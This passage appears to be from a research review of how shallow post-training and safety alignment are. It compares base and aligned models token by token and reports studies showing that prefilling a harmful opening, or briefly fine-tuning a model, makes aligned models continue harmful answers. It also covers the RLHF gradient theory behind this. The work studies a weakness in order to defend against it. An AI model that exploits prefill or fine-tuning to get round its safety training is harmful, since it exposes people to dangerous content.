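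| Base model | Plain template | URIAL | Official post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 (1.57) | 4.33 (4.29) | 4.47 (5.00) |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 (4.92) | 4.44 (4.75) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 (1.50) | 4.74 (4.96) | 4.67 (5.00) |

URIAL beat the official post-trained version in two of the three cases. Safety improved substantially even though only one of the three examples showed a refusal.

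The result looks weaker on other models and another test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of ten. With URIAL, Llama 3 70B averaged 6.40, compared with 8.74 for the official instruct version. The base version of GPT-4 with URIAL scored 7.96 in the first turn and 5.04 in the second, while the released GPT-4 scored about 9 in both. URIAL's three examples each have a single exchange, which probably explains part of the drop. Extending them to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the instruct version's 7.73.

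They also found that some of URIAL's success comes from the sampling settings. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 in the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

So a base model can produce passable assistant replies without any change to its weights, and in 2023 the best base models rivalled official chat models on single requests. The gap was wider for newer models such as Llama 3. Their post-training may do more, or MT-Bench may be harder to score well on through style, and we can't tell which from these scores.

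### What a small share of shifted tokens can hide

A 200-token reply with 6% of its tokens shifted has 12 shifted tokens. Eleven of them might be words like "However" and "Remember", while the twelfth determines whether the model refuses or complies.

Even one shifted token could be enough to change what a model does. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbor's email account. The aligned model begins "I can't help with that" and spends the rest of its 200 tokens on privacy law and on what to do about a dispute with a neighbor. The base model would have begun with "I" only 2% of the time and would usually have started listing steps. But the comparison has the base model predict each token from the aligned model's preceding text, so by the second token it is continuing from "I", and soon from "I can't". A refusal is then the most likely continuation for the base model too. The comparison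 might find only one shifted token out of 200, or 0.5%, even though the two models would do opposite things on their own.

In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, Mistral 7B with the URIAL prompt correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name. Mistral Instruct replied, "No, Facebook did not change its name." The error begins with the first word, and the rest of the sentence follows naturally from it. Here post-training seems to have changed the content of the answer as well as its style.

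In this test, the base model only predicts the next token of the aligned model's text, so it never writes a reply of its own. In the Llama 2 pair, the models' top tokens differed at 22.3% of positions. If those positions were scattered at random, a base model decoding greedily from the user's request would depart from the aligned reply at the fourth or fifth token on average. Since the differences cluster at the start, it would probably depart sooner, and from then on it would be writing a different reply. The 77.7% agreement therefore shows that the base model can continue a good answer the aligned model has begun, but not how similar the two models' answers are when each starts from the user's request.

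Ranks also conceal changes in probability. If the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.35 and post-training raises this to 0.99, the position counts as unshifted. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this kind of change with what they call the branching factor:

$$B = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\Big).$$

$H$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's replies to prompt $x$, and $N$ is their length in tokens. A model that always chooses among four equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 4. In Llama models, post-training cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of a reply it could fall from about 12 to 1.2.

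A ranking of top tokens can easily miss changes that matter when a program samples tokens instead of always taking the top one. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B and its instruct version on a set of science and engineering questions. At cautious sampling settings, the two scored about the same, 78.0% and 78.5%. When sampling from the full distributions, the base model fell to 63.5% and the instruct version only to 75.9%. Post-training had made the model much more reliable at sampling good continuations.

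Yang and colleagues' work also complicates the finding that the gap shrinks later in the reply. The branching factor usually falls as a reply gets longer, in base models as well as aligned ones. When they replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens and let the model continue, the number of plausible next tokens jumped, then fell again as the model built on its own words. Any long, coherent text seems to narrow the choices for what comes next. Two models given the same first 150 tokens of an answer would therefore tend to agree on token 151 even if post-training had changed one of them a great deal. This probably explains some of the convergence that Lin and colleagues saw.

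None of this refutes the original finding, which fits well with nudging, a method in which a base model writes the reply and a small aligned model supplies a single word wherever the base model is unsure. *Nudging* (2024) introduced the method after observing that the base model's uncertainty predicts where the two kinds of model disagree. Yang and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 70B, with the 8-billion-parameter instruct model supplying the words. Most of the insertions came early, and they lowered the base model's branching factor. A few words can evidently make a base model write like an assistant, so the number of changed words is a poor guide to how much behavior has changed.

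All 1,000 prompts, including the 200 harmful ones, were requests to a chat assistant, which post-training covers heavily. Lin and colleagues caution that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents. When a user asks for a recipe, a low share of shifted tokens suggests that the base model could already produce the recipe. In a context that post-training doesn't cover, such as managing a company's email, a low share could mean that the model still acts much as its base version would, which would worry a developer.

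### The same comparison on models trained to reason

Since 2025, several groups have applied this method to models that work through problems at length before answering. Their set-ups differ in ways that affect the numbers:

- Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared three Qwen base models with four versions of them that had gone through reinforcement learning on maths. They reversed Lin and colleagues' procedure, so that the base model wrote the solution and the trained model ranked the tokens.
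- A team at Alibaba, in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by different reinforcement learning recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. DAPO has no KL penalty and allows larger changes. The trained models wrote the text.
- Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with a reasoning model of 8 billion, on the base model's text.
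- Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with several 1.5-billion-parameter models, on the reasoning model's text.

| Study | What counts as a difference | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Akgül and colleagues | Different top token | 1.0 to 4.1% |
| *Sparse but Critical*, SimpleRL | Divergence not close to zero | under 2% |
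| *Sparse but Critical*, DAPO | Divergence not close to zero | under 17% |
| Shen and colleagues | Large disagreement in probabilities | about 8% |
| Li and colleagues | Different top token | about 20 to 30% after the opening |

The first three rows are the best evidence on reinforcement learning, because each compares a base model with its own trained version. They show fewer differences than Lin and colleagues found for chat models, where the top token differed at 22.3% of positions. Akgül and colleagues also compared the models on text written by the base model, and agreement was very high. If agreement were only an effect of reading an aligned model's text, it ought to have been weaker there. The same kind of bias may still operate in the other direction, since a trained model given the base model's half-finished solution would tend to continue it in a similar way.

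Where the two models' top tokens differed, the trained model's choice ranked about second in the base model on average. In Akgül and colleagues' table, it fell outside the base model's top five for 0.01 to 0.12% of tokens, or at most about one token in an 800-token solution, although they write that it never did. The models differed mostly where the base model was unsure, at positions with roughly 8 to 13 times the entropy of the others.

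Comparing how two models rank tokens can miss large changes in the tokens' probabilities. The Alibaba team looked only at positions where the base and trained models' probabilities diverged substantially. At around 30% of these, both models had the same top token, so the positions would count as unshifted under Lin and colleagues' categories.

Li and colleagues' much higher figure should be interpreted with care. The mismatch between the reasoning model and the ordinary ones dropped to about 20% early in the response, then rose again and stayed at about 30%. For ordinary chat models, it fell and remained low. Much of the mismatch occurred at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". It fell from about 40% at the first token of a sentence to 15% a few tokens later.

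The models differed in size by a factor of about 20, which could inflate these numbers. But size can't fully explain them, because a small reasoning model trained on similar data to the large one agreed with it closely from the start. The type of training may matter more. The 32-billion-parameter model was trained with SFT to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. In *Sparse but Critical*, SFT on Qwen2.5-32B also changed many more positions throughout the response than reinforcement learning did.

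### Swapping tokens between the models

Counting differences can't show whether they matter, so researchers let one model write and replace some of its tokens with the other model's choices. The Alibaba team did this in both directions, swapping tokens only where the two models' probabilities diverged by more than a set threshold. The table shows their results on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

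| Training recipe | Tokens inserted | Average swaps per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's, into base text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model's, into trained text | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's, into base text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model's, into trained text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

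Substituting a few dozen tokens from the SimpleRL-trained model gave the base model the full benefit of the training, and substituting a similar number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's output removed that benefit. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable and often meant the same thing to a human reader, but the solution still went wrong afterwards.

Some swap experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. Akgül and colleagues used greedy decoding and replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. The result matched the trained model's accuracy exactly, but this was guaranteed, because the procedure always chose the trained model's top-ranked token and so reproduced its solution. Their controls are more informative. Replacing the same tokens with random alternatives from the base model's top 20 did not improve accuracy.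 Inserting the trained model's tokens only where the base model was very uncertain, without checking for disagreement, recovered much or all of the gain.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, separated the effect of the first word from that of later ones. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on maths, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model habitually began with "Alright". When the researchers forced the base model to start with that word and then left it alone, it scored 13.2%, about a third of the gain from one token. (The base model's own score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, so the fraction is rough.)

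They then let the base model write but inserted the trained model's token wherever the top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training, and the average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. In Akgül and colleagues' test the output was a copy of the trained model's, but here it isn't, because the program samples the other tokens from the base model. The program still has to run the trained model at every step to find where the top choices differ, so the 4% figure doesn't measure how hard it is to know when to replace a token.

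Zhang and colleagues examined the tokens inserted in 38 correct solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses such as "Wait", or the prefix "Re". This is surprising, given how often people describe these changes as stylistic. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" according to a fixed rule cut its accuracy to 4.5%. The benefit seems to depend on using the right word at the right point in the argument, which a list of typical reasoning words doesn't capture.

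Shen and colleagues report that their 0.6-billion-parameter base model could outperform its own post-trained version if the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model chose about 8% of its tokens. This may be useful for reducing inference compute, but it is weak evidence about post-training because the larger model could be contributing knowledge that the small one never had.

The swaps support part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Base models can write well over 90% of a successful solution, so they must already have much of the necessary skill. But the swaps also show that changing a few tokens can greatly change performance, since only 29 tokens per response separated a model that solved a quarter of the problems from one that solved a twelfth.

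### Prompts outside the training subject

Most of these comparisons test maths-trained models on maths problems, so they are no better than Lin and colleagues' prompts at showing what happens in contexts that training didn't cover. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to showing this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They post-trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems alone, one with reinforcement learning and two with SFT on a larger model's solutions. They then compared the models' tokens on maths and on unrelated tasks, such as answering conversational questions and following formatting instructions.

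The SFT copies moved much further from the base model than the reinforcement learning copy did, both on maths and on the unrelated tasks. They also scored lower on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, with 42.3% and 41.4%, compared with 69.2% for the base model and 70.0% for the reinforcement learning copy. Averaged over four unrelated benchmarks, the SFT copies scored 21.1% and 29.0%, compared with 45.7% for the base model and 53.2% for the reinforcement learning copy.

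A model doesn't simply revert to its pretraining prior when a prompt falls outside the subject of its post-training. In Huan and colleagues' experiments, SFT on maths solutions changed how models answered non-maths questions, mostly for the worse. Reinforcement learning changed those answers less, perhaps because it trains on text the model itself produced and so is less likely to shift probabilities on other prompts.

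## Safety training that acts mainly on the first words of a reply

On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma-7B-1.1-IT, a Google model of similar size, started 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) counted these refusal openings in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and tested how much of the models' safety depended on them.

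They took the base versions of both models, began each reply with a refusal phrase and let the model write the rest. GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The table shows the share of harmful replies.

| Opening of the reply | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
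| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that a person who writes "I apologize, but I cannot" doesn't usually go on to give instructions. The scoring counts evasive, incoherent and moderately harmful replies as harmless, so the table shows that a refusal phrase stops the worst replies but doesn't show that the base model refuses well.

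A rough calculation shows how much a new opening alone could achieve. Suppose post-training made Llama 2 7B begin 96.1% of its replies with a refusal phrase and changed nothing else. If the phrase were "I cannot", the share of harmful replies would be about 0.961 × 16.4% + 0.039 × 68.6%, or 18%. If it were "I apologize, but I cannot", the share would be about 5%. The real chat model produced no harmful replies. So the opening could account for most of the improvement, but post-training must have done more, such as making the refusals firmer or making the other 3.9% of replies safe.

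### Divergence by position in a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow when it changes the base model's next-token probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of a reply, just enough to produce a basic refusal. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this into two conditions. For a prompt $x$, the first $t$ tokens $y_{:t}$ of a reply, and small tolerances $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, there are positions $t_1 \le t_2$ such that

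$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{data}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{:t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{:t})\big) < \varepsilon_1 \quad \text{for } t < t_1,$$

$$\big\|\,p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{:t}) - p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{:t})\,\big\| < \varepsilon_2 \quad \text{for } t > t_2.$$

Before $t_1$, the aligned model closely matches the replies in its safety data. After $t_2$, it is almost the same as the base model. This isn't a problem if the reply so far is a refusal, because the base model would continue refusing. But if the reply so far is a harmful answer, the base model would probably continue it.

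To measure this, Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers, which the chat models wouldn't write. They obtained an answer to each of the 330 instructions from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training no longer worked. At each position $k$, they then gave the aligned and base models the same instruction and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer, and calculated

$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

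For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was high at the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Lin and colleagues had found a similar decline, but on replies that the aligned model wrote itself. Here the aligned model would almost never write the text, yet its predictions still soon come close to the base model's.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that part of this decline would probably occur on any long text. Lyu and colleagues checked this on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability that base Llama models gave to the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5.

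KL divergence also doesn't indicate whether a change makes the model safer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B and found a divergence of about 1.8 at early tokens and about 0.5 later. The tokens that got a higher probability from the base model than from the aligned model were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, so a good part of the measured divergence may be stylistic.

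A low divergence late in a reply also does not prove that safety training has no effect there. Suppose that, partway through a harmful answer, the base model has a 0.001 probability of breaking off at each token. If the aligned model's probability is 0.9, the divergence at that token is at least 5.9 (using natural logarithms). If its probability is 0.1 at every token, the minimum divergence per token is only 0.37, yet the model has an 88% chance of breaking off within 20 tokens. A late divergence of 0.5 therefore does not show whether a model usually recovers or never does.

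### After an opening that isn't a refusal

A direct way to tell these cases apart is to let the aligned model continue. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first part of each harmful answer as the start of its own reply, and measured how often it went on to produce harm:

| Tokens of the harmful answer already in place | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
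| 40 | 57.0% |
| 80 | 48.2% |
| 160 | 47.9% |

After an opening of five tokens, or about four words, a model that had produced no harmful replies produced them in more than two fifths of cases. The rate doesn't keep rising with the length of the opening, perhaps because less of the answer remains to be written. Even at the peak, 43% of replies fell short of the top harmfulness score, so the model didn't always continue as the opening suggested.

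Ordinary safety tests can miss this because the probability of a whole reply is a product. Let $h$ be a harmful reply and $h_1$ its first token. Then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Qi and colleagues point out that training can reduce the rate of harmful replies to zero by reducing only how often the model starts one. Say a base model starts a harmful answer 70% of the time and completes 90% of those it starts, for an overall rate of 63%. If training lowers the first figure to 0.1%, the overall rate falls below 0.1%, and a developer who tests 300 requests will probably see no harmful replies. The model could still complete 90% of the harmful answers it starts.

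### The same measurements on newer models

The models in those experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Several groups have since run similar tests on newer models and found the same pattern in many open ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, released in July 2024, produced harmful output 47.5% of the time after four harmful tokens in Bach and colleagues' test, close to the figure for Llama 2.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, measured how often models refuse once a harmful answer has begun. With the first 25 tokens of such an answer already in place, refusals on AdvBench fell from about 100% to below 10%, including for OpenAI's open reasoning models, gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. The researchers counted a refusal only if a set phrase such as "I cannot" appeared within the next 50 tokens. A model that changed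 the subject or gave useless instructions would count as not refusing, so these numbers could overstate the harm.

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, measured harm instead of refusal phrases on 32 open models released between September 2023 and December 2025. On average, a compliant opening raised the share of harmful responses by 41 percentage points when the models answered directly and by 35 when they reasoned first. Reasoning made a large difference for some models. After a compliant opening, gpt-oss-120b produced harmful responses on AdvBench 35% of the time when it answered directly and never when it reasoned first. The two studies used different openings, and a response without a set refusal phrase isn't necessarily harmful, which may explain why this seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' result for gpt-oss.

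Among the commercial models in the same study, two Gemini 3 models went from under 2% harmful responses on AdvBench to over 75%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 stayed below 4%. The last two results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because some companies' interfaces may not let a model actually continue a half-written reply. In that case, the model may just be answering an odd-looking conversation.

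*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that training has improved. It reports how often models avoid continuing a misaligned course of action that someone else has begun in their name. GPT-5.2 avoided it about 94% of the time and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 92%, compared with 58% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. Release date predicted the result better than size did. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is larger than Claude 4.5 Haiku but came out slightly earlier, avoided it only 76% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus was the most likely to mention that something had gone wrong earlier, at about 48%, while most of the other models were below 10%.

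Researchers have also repeated the divergence measurement on models with other kinds of safety training:

- *SAVeR2* (2026) trains reasoning models to identify malicious intent before they answer. On safety prompts, the divergence from the starting model stays high at later tokens, while on general prompts it stays low.
- *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment before it commits to a decision. The divergence between versions with and without safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades.
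- *A2D* (2025) tests diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a reply in any order. There, too, the divergence declines as the reply fills up.

The first of these is an exception to the shallow pattern, although high divergence over a stretch of careful safety reasoning doesn't prove that the model would stop partway through a harmful answer. The *ShallowDefend* result suggests that safety training mostly changes the part of the output that determines what kind of reply the model gives, which in an ordinary chat model is the first few words.

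### A half-written harmful reply as an uncovered context

Safety training includes many harmful requests like those in these tests, but rarely pairs them with a reply that has already begun to comply, and a model predicts each token from both the prompt and the reply so far. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example replies, and nobody naturally writes half a set of dangerous instructions followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful beginning to learn from.

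Suppose a partly trained model complies with one harmful request in 10,000. In 100,000 training replies to such requests, only about ten would begin harmfully, and the other 99,990 would not directly train the model on what to do after a harmful opening. Earlier in training, the model complies more often and the reward penalizes those replies, but the model can avoid the penalty by changing only the opening. (The training signal also weakens at later tokens, as the next section explains.) The training objective therefore puts very little constraint on how the model continues a partial reply it almost never writes, just as it puts none on prompts with zero weight.

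If this account is right, the same words should have different effects depending on where they appear, and Li and colleagues found that they do. Compliant wording raised the rate of harm by 35 to 41 points at the start of the model's reply, but by only 3 to 5 points in the user's message. Training includes many examples of users trying to persuade the model to give harmful replies, but far fewer in which the model's own reply has already become harmful.

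The position in the reply matters less than the kind of text the model is continuing. A safe opening evidently protects the model only as long as the text after it stays safe. Lyu and colleagues tested replies that began as refusals and turned into harmful answers partway through. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT continued with harmful content in more than 75% of these cases, even though the replies opened with the words that safety training favors.

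Zhang and colleagues' work suggests that the models often detect the harm without acting on it. Chat models receive a special marker where the assistant's turn begins. When the researchers inserted this marker in the middle of a reply, a simple classifier could use the model's internal state at the marker to tell harmful text from harmless text with more than 99.5% accuracy. The marker also restored refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time when the marker was inserted after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The inserted marker makes the context look like the start of a reply, where safety training supplied its examples. It was less effective at restoring refusals in models with weaker safety training, such as one of DeepSeek's small reasoning models, even though the classifier still detected the harm almost every time.

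## Why the training signal fades after the first tokens, and how to extend it

A model that rarely begins a harmful answer gets little practice at abandoning one. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that more practice wouldn't necessarily help. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, RLHF provides no training signal for changing what a model writes after the reply's harmfulness is settled, however long or well the model is trained. How much this explains depends on whether real replies meet those conditions.

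### Expected harm, one token at a time

Young considers a single prompt and a score, $\text{Harm}(y)$, that runs from 0 to 1 for each complete reply $y$. Training minimizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\text{Harm}(y)] + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm counts. This is the usual RLHF objective with harm as a negative reward and $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$.

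The score applies to the whole reply, so Young first spreads it over the tokens. Let $h_t$ be the harm to expect once the first $t$ tokens are in place, averaged over all the ways the model might finish:

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t].$$

Before the reply begins, $h_0$ is the model's average harm on this prompt. When the reply ends, $h_T$ is its actual score. In between, each token changes the estimate by $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, and the final score is $h_0$ plus all of these changes. Averaged over the possible next tokens, $\Delta_t$ is zero, because $h_{t-1}$ already takes any predictable rise or fall into account. (Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale.)

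To reduce expected harm, training moves the weights $\theta$ along a gradient. By a standard identity, the gradient of expected harm is the average of $\text{Harm}(y)$ times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)$, and the second factor is a sum over tokens. Each term of that sum, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, is called a score function. It is the direction in which to move the weights to make token $y_t$ more likely. Multiplying everything out gives one product for each pair of a harm change $\Delta_s$ and a score function at position $t$. Most of the products average to zero:

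- If $s$ comes before $t$, the model already has a fixed $\Delta_s$ when it chooses $y_t$. The score function averages to zero over the possible tokens, because making one token more likely makes others less likely.
- If $s$ comes after $t$, then $\Delta_s$ averages to zero whichever token the model chose at $t$.

Only the products with $s = t$ remain:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}_{y_t \mid y_{<t}}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

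A position therefore contributes to the gradient only if the choice of token there affects the expected harm. Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ tokens determine the harm score. No later token can change $h_t$, so every position after $k$ contributes exactly zero. A position's contribution is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$, where $I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$ is the average squared change in expected harm at that position, so positions where the choice of token matters only slightly contribute little.

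### A reply with two choices

Suppose a reply consists of only two choices. The base model first refuses with probability 0.3 or complies with probability 0.7. If it complies, it writes a long answer with probability 0.6 or a short one with probability 0.4. Both answers have a harm of 1, and a refusal has a harm of 0.

Expected harm starts at 0.7, and the first choice moves it to 1 if the model complies or 0 if it refuses. Suppose a single weight sets the log-odds of complying. The score function for that weight is 0.3 when the model complies and −0.7 when it refuses, so its covariance with $h_1$ is 0.7 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.21. At the second choice, $h_2$ is 1 whether the answer is long or short, so the covariance is zero.

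The optimum follows the same pattern. With $\lambda = 5$, it multiplies the probability of every compliant reply by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067, and then rescales:

$$\pi^*(\text{comply}) = \frac{0.7\,e^{-5}}{0.3 + 0.7\,e^{-5}} \approx 0.015.$$

The trained model complies about 1.5% of the time. The KL divergence at the first choice is 0.985 × ln(0.985/0.3) + 0.015 × ln(0.015/0.7), or about 1.11 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). At the second choice it is zero, because the long and short answers are both weighted by $e^{-5}$. That factor cancels, so after a compliant opening the model still splits 60/40 between them. Raising $\lambda$ to 50 would nearly eliminate compliant openings but would not change the 60/40 split.

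### Replies that can still turn back

In this example, a model that has started to comply cannot stop, but in real replies it usually can. A model that has written "Sure, the first thing you need is" can still stop before telling the reader anything harmful. Those words predict harm only because the model tends to finish what it starts, so the point at which harm becomes predictable depends on the model as well as on the text. A horizon in Young's strict sense is even rarer, because language models give every token some probability. Until the reply has done all the harm it can, there is always some chance that the model will stop complying.

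Adding a way back changes the optimum considerably. Suppose that after a compliant opening, the base model breaks off 5% of the time without causing any harm. With $\lambda = 5$ again, the probabilities are:

| Reply | Base model | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once | 30.0% | 88.4% |
| Complies, then breaks off | 3.5% | 10.3% |
| Complies and finishes | 66.5% | 1.3% |

The chance that the model breaks off after a compliant opening rises from 5% to 89%. The same objective now favors a model that reliably recovers. Young claims that standard objectives can't produce deep safety however well they are optimized, but this seems right only for the part of a reply where the harm score can no longer change.

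Trained models don't recover nearly this well, and Young's formula suggests why, since its outer average runs over beginnings that the model itself writes. Let $p$ be the probability of a compliant opening and $c$ the probability of finishing the answer after one, so that expected harm is $pc$. The gradient of harm is $c\,p(1-p)$ for the log-odds of opening and $p\,c(1-c)$ for the log-odds of finishing. At the start these are about 0.20 and 0.033. Once training has cut compliant openings to 1%, the gradient for finishing is only about 0.0005 if $c$ is still 0.95, a seventieth of its starting value. The model could still reach the better optimum in principle, but most of the pressure to do so disappears once it learns to open with a refusal.

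Later tokens can still change even when they contribute nothing to the training signal, because the same weights produce every token. An update driven by the first word also changes the probabilities at the fiftieth. Young works through this case in an appendix and predicts that aligned models will differ from base models late in a reply without being more likely to turn back from a harmful one. Young doesn't test the prediction, and the supporting proof shows only that late changes can't correlate with harm once the harm is already determined. That is true by definition and doesn't apply to replies where turning back would still help.

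An experiment by Bach and colleagues suggests that the late changes matter for safety. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the first four tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. At each step, they lowered the scores of tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the aligned model did, which exaggerated the differences post-training had made. Harmful output fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most benchmark scores moved by less than two points. Exaggerating the differences shouldn't have helped if they had nothing to do with harm. The test isn't clean, though, because four tokens into an answer, much of its harmful content is still undecided.

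Young's formula also implies that the signal should fall on whichever tokens decide the outcome, wherever they are in the reply. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) offers some support from diffusion language models, which fill in a reply over many steps. Before the first step, the researchers fixed a refusal phrase or a compliant phrase at different positions in a 128-token reply. At every position they tested, the refusal phrase made base models much safer and the compliant phrase made post-trained models much more harmful. In *ShallowDefend*, overwriting the decision the model commits to before it replies made the reply safer or more harmful, depending on the new decision.

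### Weak gradients and predictable text

Bach and colleagues propose a different explanation, incomplete learning. In their account, gradients weaken with position even where the text so far hasn't settled whether the reply will be harmful. An early token influences every prediction after it, so the weights that produce it receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term. As a result, safety training only partly changes the model's preferences late in a reply.

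This argument is hard to reconcile with how these networks train. Each token of a training reply has its own term in the loss, and the gradient from that term passes through the same number of layers at position 5 as at position 500. The main evidence is also indirect. Bach and colleagues count "base-favored tokens", to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts the count falls from 45 in the first few positions to 35 after about 15 tokens, and in harmless ones from 30 to 25. But a token also becomes base-favored when training succeeds in making it less likely, so the count can't show whether learning is finished. The paper also describes comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 with the instruct version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may not come from post-training.

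Lyu and colleagues look instead at how predictable the training text is. Suppose supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reply "I can't help with that". The base model rarely starts this way, so training on the first words changes it substantially. After "I can't", it already gives a high probability to something like "help with that", so training on those later words changes it little. Lyu and colleagues call this tendency to continue a reply the way it began autoregressive consistency. They prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, a small change in the weights shifts its next-token probabilities by at most $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ per unit of change, where $C$ limits how strongly the scores behind those probabilities can respond. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factor $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ is 0.14. They extend the result to many steps of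 SFT or DPO, as long as the weights don't move too far in total.

Real text isn't that predictable. The measured average probability is about 0.5, which gives a factor of 1, or no reduction. But that average probably mixes nearly certain tokens with very uncertain ones, so the mechanism could still weaken training on many late tokens. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe their measurements as evidence for a softer version of their assumption.

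The best direct evidence for this explanation comes from fine-tuning that undoes safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The gradient was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, and six training steps raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. When they repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that mainly kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, the rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. Apparently, the chat model could already predict much of a harmful answer once the answer had begun, so fine-tuning only had to change the opening.

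The predictability account also covers some training that Young's proof doesn't. Young includes DPO among the methods the analysis applies to, but the proof assumes that the model writes its own replies. In DPO for safety, each training pair contains a complete harmful reply, and training pushes down the probability of every token in it, so even the late tokens get some signal, though it may be weak.

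These mechanisms could all operate at once. They suggest a similar remedy, which is to train the model on contexts where a harmful answer has already started, using continuations it would otherwise be unlikely to produce.

### Training on replies that turn back

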